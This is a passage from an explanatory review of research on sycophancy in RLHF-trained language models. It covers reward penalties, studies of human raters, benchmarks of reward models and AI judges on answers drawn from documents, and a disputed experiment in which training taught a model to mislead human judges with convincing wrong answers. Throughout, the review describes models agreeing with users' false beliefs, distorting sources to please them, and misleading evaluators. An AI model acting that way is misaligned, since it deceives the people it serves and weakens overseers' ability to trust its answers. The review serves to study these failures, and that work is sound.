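If agreement spreads because it earns extra reward, a developer can subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest correction that keeps a model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting model did. Among all models that meet this condition, exactly one is closest, in KL divergence, to what uncorrected training would have produced. A developer can reach it by running ordinary RLHF with a penalty λ on agreeing answers, where

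λ(x) = max( 0, (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀) )

In the example with a constant gap, λ is 0.49 at every pressure. Subtracting it from the reward of each bent summary keeps their share at 20%, its level before training, while the reward still affects everything else about the summaries. When training would already reduce agreement, the penalty is zero. A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also derives a version with a single penalty for all prompts that express a false belief.

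Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, to score each answer for sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. The task was to comment on a poem that the user claimed to like or dislike. They measured how much the user's stated opinion changed the tone of the comment, using GPT-4 to judge which comments were more positive.

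They tested best-of-N on 300 poems with up to 32 draws, using UltraRM, a reward model trained on both human and AI-generated preferences. As N grew, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely. With the penalty, the comments followed it less closely. They left open whether the penalty makes answers worse in other ways. The user supplies the poem, but praise for it can't be checked against the text the way a claim about a trial can be checked against its source.

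Their other reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy under best-of-N even without a penalty. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that it may have escaped direct human bias because its preference data was entirely AI-generated, or that it may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. However, a model trained by reinforcement learning on Starling-RM was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. Optimising the same reward by different methods can evidently have different effects, at least when the effects are small.

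For answers about documents, the hard part of applying a penalty is detecting which answers deserve it. A detector that only compares an answer with the user's beliefs would penalise an accurate summary of a successful trial if the user already believed the trial had succeeded. Detecting answers that distort the source also requires comparing them with the source, a check that raters were skipping. Shapira and colleagues expect even agreement to be hard to detect, because selective framing makes neutrality hard to tell from soft endorsement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

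Another option is to replace the reward. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used no human preferences. Their method samples a group of answers to a question, each with a prediction of how the group will answer, and rewards an answer for being more common than the group predicted. It also rewards accurate predictions. On true/false questions, the share of answers that flipped under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%. This supports the view that the content of the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, determines which way a model drifts. The method relies on counting how many answers agree, which is harder for summaries of a forty-page report than for true/false answers.

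### Where the theory may not apply

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is idealised. It assumes a reward model with infinite data and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and training can exploit their errors in ways the theorems leave out. Companies also often use larger, private reward models that may behave differently from the three public ones. The paper doesn't test its penalty in training or check whether a minimal correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

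A more basic difficulty comes from OLMo 3, a family of open language models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter version gave in to users more than doubled during DPO. For most of the preference pairs in that stage, the developers had labelled a strong model's answer the winner and a weak model's answer the loser, without anyone judging the answers. Training on these pairs alone made the model more sycophantic than the full DPO data did, while training only on pairs judged by a GPT model produced less than half of the full effect.

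In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge search the same data for sycophancy. The judge flagged under 1% of the data, and it flagged more of the losing answers than the winning ones. The suspected explanation is that the strong model was more than ten times as sycophantic as the weak one, and that training passed on this difference through pairs that had nothing to do with agreement. Shapira and colleagues' account of reward learning doesn't cover this effect, because it treats each prompt separately. Sycophantic answers could therefore become more common after preference training even if no rater favoured one.

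The OLMo 3 result also suggests that a penalty's effect depends on what it penalises. When Fel and colleagues penalised individual answers during DPO, they did no better than by lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy but gives up some of the benefits of training. They did better by penalising how much the model's preference for the winning answer depended on an internal direction associated with sycophancy. This kept sycophancy near its SFT level and preserved the benchmark gains.

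In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) derive sycophancy without any reward for agreement. In their model, a company wants its assistant to look as reliable on the user's topic as its advertising suggests. If the user checks every answer equally often, the company does best by moving answers away from what the user expected, because a well-informed source would depart further from expectations. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards the user's expectations, where they are checked less. Users who open the trial report only when told that the drug failed would create this incentive, however carefully they read it. The theorems describe what would benefit a company, but they don't establish that any company trains its models this way.

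## Studies of human raters: what people prefer in answers that cite sources

The arguments so far assume that raters often miss a mismatch between an answer and its source. The largest body of evidence on this comes from members of the public. In March 2025, Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare AI models, opened a section called Search Arena for models that search the web. Volunteers typed in their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models, and could vote for the one they preferred. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, released 24,069 of these conversations and 12,652 votes, collected over seven weeks.

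For a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI pipeline to check whether the cited pages supported the claims attached to them. The pipeline split each answer into claims, paired each claim with the page it cited, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts validated some of the labels.

The researchers then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with an overall strength for each model and a term for each kind of citation. Each term's coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning when an answer exceeds its rival by one unit on that term. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a one-unit advantage in either would win an otherwise equal answer about 57% of the votes. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

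The figures measure rescaled differences in counts, so they don't show that voters valued one irrelevant citation as much as one supporting citation. But they give no sign that voters penalised irrelevant citations, as they presumably would have if they had often opened the links and cared about what they found. The result for contradictions is harder to interpret, because an effect would be difficult to detect if contradictions were rare.

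The researchers found that citations labelled irrelevant failed in several ways. Some models invented a connection to the page or cited something only loosely related. Others stated an inference that differed subtly from what the page said. These inferences resemble answers distorted to suit the user, although the pipeline did not record whether they favoured what the user hoped to hear.

Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. An answer with many citations may also cover more of the question, and voters may have preferred it for that coverage. Longer answers also won more often, with a coefficient of 0.33. Labelling mistakes would make the two citation coefficients more similar, since some citations counted as irrelevant would actually be supporting ones. A cleaner test would show different voters the same answer, with its citations either unchanged or replaced with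 irrelevant pages.

However, three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the voter 68% of the time, leaving out ties, against 50% by chance, so the votes were not random. Voters also seem to have cared which sites an answer cited. They slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not current enough. A reader can recognise a Wikipedia link without opening it, but has to open it to check whether the page supports the claim.

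### Rating first and checking afterwards

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in early 2023 and paid 34 annotators to assess the answers. Each annotator rated how helpful and informative an answer seemed before checking its citations, so this rating is close to a measure of plausibility.

| Search engine | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Citations that support their claim | Sentences fully supported by citations |
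|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The engine with the most accurate citations got the lowest usefulness rating, and the engine with the least accurate got the highest. The correlation is −0.96, but it covers only four engines, whose ratings differ by less than 0.3 of a point. Still, it is notable that annotators found YouChat the most useful when almost nine in ten of its sentences lacked full support from a citation.

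Liu and colleagues think copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased sentences from the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate even when the sentences didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which annotators had good reason to find unhelpful. The study shows that an answer can seem very useful to people who find minutes later that much of it lacks support, but it doesn't show that people like inaccurate citations.

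Citations were least reliable on the most open-ended questions. On essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, 68% of citations supported their claims, compared with about 82% on factual questions that Wikipedia answers in both a paragraph and a short phrase. The question of whether a trial shows that a drug works is more like the essay questions, because no single passage answers it.

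In the same study, annotators took about four minutes to rate an answer with citations and check them all. Liu and colleagues paid them $1 for each such answer and 38 cents for each one without citations. These were short answers about web pages, not long reports.

A confident tone can affect raters as well. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this with generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers. Assertiveness also skewed their judgements when they marked errors, so asking raters to look for mistakes instead of choosing a favourite can't fully solve the problem. The paper concludes that overall preference scores give too little weight to factuality and inconsistency, and offers preliminary evidence that RLHF disproportionately increases models' assertiveness.

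In the heart-failure example, the difference "could easily be due to chance" according to the faithful summary, but the trial "shows" a benefit according to the unfaithful one. A rater who prefers confident wording would lean towards the unfaithful summary, even if they didn't care whether the drug works.

### Convincing errors against corrections

Raters may also reward agreement itself. The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Anthropic researchers used 15,000 comparisons from the company's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, friendly, concise or authoritative they were. The researchers used these features to predict which answer people had chosen, and were right on 71% of the comparisons held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter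 reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness also helped. Each feature had a small effect, changing the probability that raters preferred an answer by at most about six percentage points when the others were held equal. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone mattered more than agreement with the user.

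Like the Search Arena result, this is a correlation based on an AI model's labels. GPT-4 judged truthfulness without looking anything up. The "better supported" feature measured whether an answer used references and citations as evidence, not whether those references backed up its claims.

To make raters choose between agreement and truth, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed convincingly and had an advantage, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick it from 4,096 drafts. Five crowdworkers chose between the two replies without the internet or other fact-checking tools.

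Crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, those that Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true. This is fairly encouraging for preference training, given how strong the wrong answers were. But many of the misconceptions concern general knowledge, so crowdworkers may already have known the truth. Raters can't rely on general knowledge for the main outcome of an unfamiliar trial, so the results on harder misconceptions are probably the better guide to what raters do when they haven't read the source.

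The researchers suggest that pooling more people's judgements could improve a reward model. Pooling works when raters make different mistakes. If none of them has opened the trial report, adding more raters like them won't supply the fact they are all missing.

The crowdworkers were also not the people who held the misconceptions. The experiment therefore tests whether crowdworkers prefer answers with convincing errors, and gives little evidence on whether people who ask questions prefer answers that tell them what they hope to hear.

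The reward model used to train Claude 2, which learned about helpfulness from human judgements, behaved similarly. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above the full correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, the agreeing reply scored higher 95% of the time when the truthful reply corrected the user without explanation. A summary containing only "the trial does not show this" might do just as badly against a detailed and misleading one.

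### What happened when the researchers selected for high scores

The researchers then applied best-of-N with the same reward model, drawing up to 32 answers from an earlier version of Claude. Selection made the model less likely to accept a wrong answer the user had suggested, or to go along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. So the reward model favoured correction on balance, at least for these tasks.

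The reward model could have favoured correction more. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored, it consistently selected less sycophantic answers. In another test, they drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree with the misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers that the reward model selected without that request were still sycophantic, whereas an ideal selector that always preferred a truthful answer would have cut this to about 25%.

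During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to adjust its feedback on an argument to suit the user's opinion of it. Under best-of-N with the same reward model, repeating mistakes about poems had become less common. Papadatos and Freedman saw a similar reversal with one of their reward models, so best-of-N results don't reliably predict the effects of full training. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which suggests that pretraining and SFT had contributed.

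### Deserved agreement and different raters

Agreeing with a user is often right, and the analysis of Anthropic's preference data didn't separate those cases from flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them with an AI judge that first assesses whether the user's claim is valid and then grades how far an answer endorses it. The judge matched the majority view of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The researchers ran it on Anthropic's dataset, on votes from Chatbot Arena, and on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

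| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% figure is close to the 62% used earlier to illustrate amplification. However, much of this preference was for justified agreement. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of about 14 percentage points in both Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena.

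The datasets differed when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, agreeing with the user was a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, a 3-point advantage in Anthropic's data, and a slight disadvantage in Community Alignment. When the user's claim had higher stakes, the preference for agreement was stronger in Chatbot Arena and weaker in Anthropic's data. Across the datasets, the preference was stronger when users signalled that they weren't open to disagreement. A user who asks a model to explain "how this trial shows the drug works" is arguably signalling this.

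Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter. But they add that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, and a model could still learn to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

The contrast between datasets affects how much weight Search Arena deserves, because its voters used the same website as Chatbot Arena's. Volunteers judging answers to their own questions may reward unwarranted agreement more than paid annotators with instructions do. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so the raters may not explain the whole gap. Volunteers are also a reasonable stand-in for people who press a thumbs-up button in a chatbot, and OpenAI has used that kind of feedback in training.

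### Do people prefer an agreeable assistant?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments, with 2,405 participants, that varied whether a reply agreed with the person while keeping the question the same. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches.

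Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the endorsing assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair. In one experiment, the researchers separately varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. This did not significantly affect the quality ratings, so a friendlier tone is unlikely to explain why the endorsing replies were rated higher.

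In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared the approving assistant only with a disapproving one. They had no neutral condition, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have favoured praise or just disliked criticism.

Two other experiments suggest that dislike of criticism explains much of it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary model with three altered versions, one told to put accuracy before agreement and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model. Yet in a separate test, it was right 82% of the time when a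 user pushed back, compared with 60% for the ordinary model. The sycophantic versions were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary model.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra sycophancy can make people like a chatbot less. They had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, in some cases after talking to a chatbot. People rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and in the more sycophantic version the difference was 59 points. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as people want.

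If that is right, raters would push a blunt model towards agreement, but the pressure would fade once it was about as agreeable as current assistants. A result in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) fits this less well. After 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People may want different things from a conversation than from help with an investment.

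None of these experiments on agreeable assistants involved a source document, and it isn't clear which of them is most like a request for a summary. A patient deciding whether to take the heart-failure drug needs to know that the trial failed, but someone writing a sales brochure for it might prefer the distorted summary even after reading the report.

How much checking can help depends on which of these two people is typical. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), registered in May 2026, describes an experiment that would help to show which one is, but gives no results. Eight hundred people answer 30 multiple-choice questions and, after each one, rate an AI's answer. Whether the AI's answer is correct and whether it agrees with theirs both vary at random. Half of the people learn the correct answer before they give their rating, and half learn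 it afterwards.

If people who already know the truth still give higher ratings to wrong but agreeable answers, getting raters to read the source would not be enough.

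## Tests of reward models and AI judges on answers drawn from documents

A language model can grade answers fast enough to check each one against its source. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip to score about 52 pairs of answers a minute, with the source passages included. Raters may reward plausible answers over faithful ones because checking sources takes too long. That reason does not apply to a model this fast, but the model may still not use the source it is given.

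Researchers test reward models and AI judges on pairs of answers where they already know which is better. For the heart-failure trial, a test item would consist of the report, the user's question, the faithful summary and the distorted one. A reward model scores each summary separately and is right if the faithful one scores higher, which would happen half the time by chance. An AI judge reads both summaries together and picks the better one. Many judges tend to favour the first answer, or the second, because of its position, so researchers often run each item twice with the order swapped. If they count only the items that the judge gets right both times, random guessing would score 25%.

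### Does the grader use the source?

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, *RAG-RewardBench*. They took questions from 18 datasets, had 24 models answer them from retrieved documents, and had four commercial models rate the answers for qualities such as correctness and faithfulness. They kept 1,485 pairs in which one answer was rated moderately higher than the other. These ratings correlated well with a human annotator's (0.84) on a sample of 300 pairs.

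Skywork-Critic-70B, the best of 45 graders, chose the higher-rated answer 78.3% of the time, compared with 69.2% for GPT-4o. Accuracy was about ten points lower on pairs that tested citations than on pairs that tested general helpfulness.

These scores may overstate how well graders compare answers with documents. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues deleted the documents from the benchmark and retested four general-purpose reward models. Accuracy fell by only three to five points, and the best model still got 70% of pairs right. Without the documents, the models could rely only on the answers themselves and what they had learned in training.

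Coman and colleagues think the benchmark is at fault, because its AI-generated pairs can often be judged without the documents. If so, a high score is weak evidence that a grader prefers faithful answers. The benchmark also doesn't show whether reward models ignore documents they need, which takes a different test.

### A test with an order of criteria

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers to be judged by a fixed order of criteria. The grader first considers whether the right answer is a refusal because the source lacks the information. If neither answer is a refusal, the grader chooses the more faithful one, or the more complete one if they are equally faithful, or the more concise one if they are also equally complete. Each pair tests one step of this order.

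To check that people have similar priorities, Xu and colleagues looked at 411 human comparisons of summaries. The preferred summary was at least as factual as the other in 94% of them, but that figure includes 301 cases where the two were equally factual. In the other 110, people preferred the more factual summary about 77% of the time.

The best of the 20 judges they tested was o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, which was right in both orders on 55.3% of pairs.

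Coman and colleagues then trained reward models for answers drawn from documents. They started from a public set of search queries with matching web pages and had several open models answer the queries. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled whether each answer addressed the question and whether the documents supported it. The preferred answer in a pair had to do both, while the rejected one either missed the question or made unsupported claims. In a tenth of the pairs, the documents lacked a passage needed for the answer, and the preferred response was that the model couldn't answer.

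They trained on 4,000 of these pairs, whereas some general-purpose reward models used up to 2.4 million. The table compares their largest model with o1 and with Skywork-27B, the best general-purpose reward model they tested. The o1 figures come from the better of its two runs, so chance is 50% throughout.

| What the pair tests | o1 | Skywork-27B | RAGferee-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a needless refusal | 98% | 89% | 92% |
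| Preferring a justified refusal | 54% | 23% | 82% |
| Faithfulness of answers to questions | 90% | 77% | 87% |
| Faithfulness of summaries | 67% | 61% | 76% |
| Completeness of answers to questions | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| Completeness of summaries | 81% | 70% | 65% |
| Conciseness of answers to questions | 34% | 44% | 77% |
| Conciseness of summaries | 46% | 50% | 57% |
| Overall | 66% | 60% | 75% |

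Each row except the last is based on about 250 pairs, so differences of a few points could be noise. The gain in faithfulness on summaries is probably real, and it matters because human annotators had identified the errors in those summaries. The researchers produced many of the unfaithful answers to questions by telling a model to write something unsupported, which may make those answers easier to spot.

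When Coman and colleagues trained the same model without the documents or the labels for factual support, its overall accuracy fell to 57%, about the same as that of the general-purpose reward models. The improvement therefore depended on training the model to compare answers with documents.

### Refusals, length and quotations

The general-purpose reward models did worst on justified refusals. Skywork-27B scored the refusal above the invented answer in only 23% of pairs, and its 8-billion-parameter relative did so in 8%. Franzone and colleagues found a rate of 2% for a similar model. The refusals and invented answers were about equally long, so a preference for longer answers can't explain this.

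One question is how much lower the largest lake in New Hampshire sits than nearby Lake Kanasatka. The source gives the lakes' locations and sizes but not their elevations, and the better response says so. The other also says the information is missing, but then supplies "typical elevations" and calculates a difference of six feet.

Training a model to be a judge seems to cause part of the problem. Xu and colleagues compared two judges with Llama-3.1-8B, the model both were fine-tuned from. Llama preferred a justified refusal, whichever order the two answers appeared in, 43% of the time, but the judges did so only 22% and 26% of the time. The judges also rejected needless refusals more than 70% of the time, up from 28% before the training. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges learned to prefer answers that attempt the question because the training data contained few justified refusals.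 A reward model with this preference would penalise an assistant for admitting that a document doesn't contain what the user wants.

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. In many of the pairs that test conciseness, a model had padded a good answer with direct quotations from the source, after being told that this would make the answer more authoritative. With the answers shown in one order, o1 preferred the concise one only 34% of the time. When Xu and colleagues told it to judge conciseness alone, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 15% to 64%. It could evidently recognise the padding, but often didn't count it against the answer unless told to. Some of these choices may be reasonable, because an answer with more quotations can look more complete, and completeness ranks above conciseness in the benchmark.

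A grading method can also favour short answers over long ones. Franzone and colleagues graded each answer by the total log-probability that a language model gave to its words, and every extra word lowers that total. Most of the small models they tested this way did well on conciseness and badly on completeness.

An answer's structure can also mislead a grader. Franzone and colleagues reviewed 40 mistakes by their best grader and attributed 28% of them to missed unfaithfulness in long answers. The unfaithful answer in these pairs was often fluent and closely followed the source's structure. Neither ContextualJudgeBench nor RAG-RewardBench varies how confident the answers sound, so they don't show whether graders share human raters' preference for assertive wording.

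A judge's explanation is a limited guide to what swayed it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations behind correct choices. By its assessment, judges usually cited the right reason on faithfulness and refusals, but often not on completeness and conciseness. An older study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), gave models two paragraphs that supported opposite answers to a question and recorded which one the model's answer followed. It also asked the models directly whether each paragraph was convincing. The two measures had little correlation, so a model's own account of what persuades it may be wrong.

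### Long documents and unfamiliar facts

Most of these tests use short sources. The passages in ContextualJudgeBench average about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or a page and a half. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on sources of up to 128,000 tokens. On questions about a single document, one judge was right almost every time when the source was under 1,000 tokens. When the source was 4,000 tokens, or roughly six pages, all four were right less than half the time. The heart-failure report could easily be longer than six pages.

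The judges did not necessarily prefer plausible errors in these cases, since some failed to give a verdict in the required format and others wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict. The benchmark also ranks answers by automatic measures, such as how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and a faithful summary can score badly on those. All four judges were open models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, so larger and newer ones may do better.

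Tang and colleagues recovered part of the loss through training. They had a strong model judge answers using only the relevant parts of a document, then trained smaller judges to reach the same verdicts when given the whole document. One 8-billion-parameter model improved from 45% to 68% on pairs of summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model, scored 57.5%.

Reward models can also be wrong about facts. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that when a model meets a question beyond its knowledge, its answer tends to resemble those attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The model learns to say "I don't know" if those examples were labelled that way, and to guess if they had confident answers. The researchers found that similar errors in reward models can seriously undermine reinforcement learning meant to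 make answers more factual. Controlling how the reward model behaves on unfamiliar material reduced the damage and improved training on biographies and on plots of books and films.

Those tasks depended on what the reward model had learned. When the trial report is in its input, a reward model only needs to find the main outcome and give it more weight than a familiar-sounding claim that drugs of this type work.

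### How much better graders are in 2026

Reward models and AI judges still made many mistakes in tests published in 2026. On the retrieval questions in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 70.6%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 60.4%. All three models date from 2025. In September 2026, Franzone and colleagues reported scores between 46% and 62% for small open models and specialist reward models on 373 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, where chance was 50%. Many of the models tested were older or smaller, so these results are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models judge answers.

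Franzone and colleagues raised one 8-billion-parameter grader's score from 57% to 73% by training it with DPO on pairs that rewarded faithful answers and justified refusals. Its preference for justified refusals rose from 30% to 78%. Its accuracy in judging whether summaries were faithful stayed at 57%, although that figure comes from only a few dozen pairs. Graders may learn to recognise justified refusals more easily than subtle misstatements in summaries.

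The choice of judge can also affect whether one model looks more faithful than another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot, tested two models on 30 questions that the supplied text only partly answered. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku's own answers scored higher than the other model's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more claims that went beyond the text in both models' answers, and the gap disappeared. The paper suggests that Haiku was mostly too lenient in general, not biased towards itself. A standard automatic faithfulness measure was too strict, flagging all 20 answers in a hand-checked sample, including five that the author considered clean.

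Better reward models also seem to select better answers. Jin and colleagues used seven reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to questions that required combining several documents. Reward models that scored higher on the matching part of their benchmark generally brought larger gains in accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.80. Accuracy here means that the selected answer contained the correct facts, so an accurate answer could still distort its source in other ways.

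### What these tests leave out

A grader that misses the omission in the bent summary of the heart-failure trial might judge both summaries equally faithful and then choose between them on completeness. In comparisons of complete and incomplete summaries, o1 did well, scoring 81%, but reward models given Coman and colleagues' specialised training did no better than general-purpose ones. Because faithfulness is judged before completeness, the bent summary could even be preferred to one that reports the main outcome but contains a small unsupported detail.

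The definition of completeness also matters. Xu and colleagues told judges that an answer is complete if it "addresses all aspects of the question". If the question is how the trial shows that the drug works, a judge could decide that the null result isn't one of those aspects.

These benchmarks also don't vary what the asker hopes to hear. They test whether graders prefer plausible errors to faithful answers, but provide little evidence about whether graders prefer answers that please the asker. The experiments in which reward models favoured agreement on 30 to 40% of prompts didn't involve documents.

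Franzone and colleagues found what may be a related problem when they gave an 8-billion-parameter model yes-or-no questions about US housing law, together with the relevant statutes. Before training, the model preferred "yes" almost every time and was right on only 0.3% of the questions whose answer was "no". After training on document-based preferences, it was right on 74% of those questions, but its accuracy where the answer was "yes" fell from 100% to 61%.

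## A disputed training experiment: arguing for wrong answers about a story

Tests of reward models show which answers score highly, but not what a language model learns from training on those scores. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on such scores to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. RLHF made the model no more accurate, but human judges approved its wrong answers much more often.

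The original team and the researchers who re-ran its code disagree about how much can be inferred about ordinary RLHF from this result. It looks like direct evidence that preference training can teach a model to misrepresent a text convincingly, but the second team found that the model had seen only the opening of each story during training, and that the reward model had seen none of the story.

### How the experiment worked

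The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or seven to eight pages. Several people with no time limit had established the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept only that answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a guess would be right half the time. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on 531 examples of answers with arguments, then trained it by reinforcement learning using one of two reward models. The general reward model had learned from 38,716 comparisons made by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The task-specific one had learned from people's evaluations of answers and arguments like those the model would write. These evaluators had been told to do their best and had no time limit.

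Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for instance by instructing them to deceive or training them on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would learn to mislead people from a reward that was merely imperfect. They described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and the dispute later centred on that description.

To measure the effect, they hired 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had dropped ten other candidates after a trial round, including some who agreed blindly with the model. Each judge saw the question, both options, the model's argument and the story, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Judges earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They didn't know whether an argument came from the model before or after RLHF, and no judge saw the same question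 twice.

Unlike a rater who never opens the source, these judges had it in front of them, but for only three minutes. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token story, so the judges could read perhaps a fifth of it or search it for a few key passages.

### What happened to accuracy and approval

Wen and colleagues found that with the general reward model, accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points, to about the level of guessing, while approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 points. The table also shows results for a second task, programming.

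| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair. It contains the paper's headline figures, a rise of 24.1 points on the stories (with the task-specific reward model) and 18.3 points on programming. Each comparison uses roughly 100 questions, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

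Better writing alone could raise approval, but it should do so for right answers as well as wrong ones. The published figures suggest that approval rose mostly for wrong answers. If about half of the answers are right, the change in overall approval is the average of the changes for right and wrong answers, and the change in the error rate is half the difference between them. Adding the changes in overall approval and error rate therefore gives the change in approval for wrong answers, and subtracting the second from the first gives the change for right answers. With the general reward model, approval rose by about 17 points for wrong answers (9.4 + 7.4) and by only 2 for right ones (9.4 − 7.4). With the task-specific reward model, it rose by about 22 points for wrong answers and fell by about 10 for right ones.

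Error rates rose for 76% of judges with the general reward model and 71% with the task-specific one, so a few gullible judges don't account for the increase. Nor had the judges become lazier, since they used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF.

The scoring may exaggerate the effect a little. Wen and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" as disapproval, so a judge who moved from doubt to mild agreement with a wrong answer would add to the measured rise in approval. However, judges also became more likely to have complete confidence in wrong answers about the stories.

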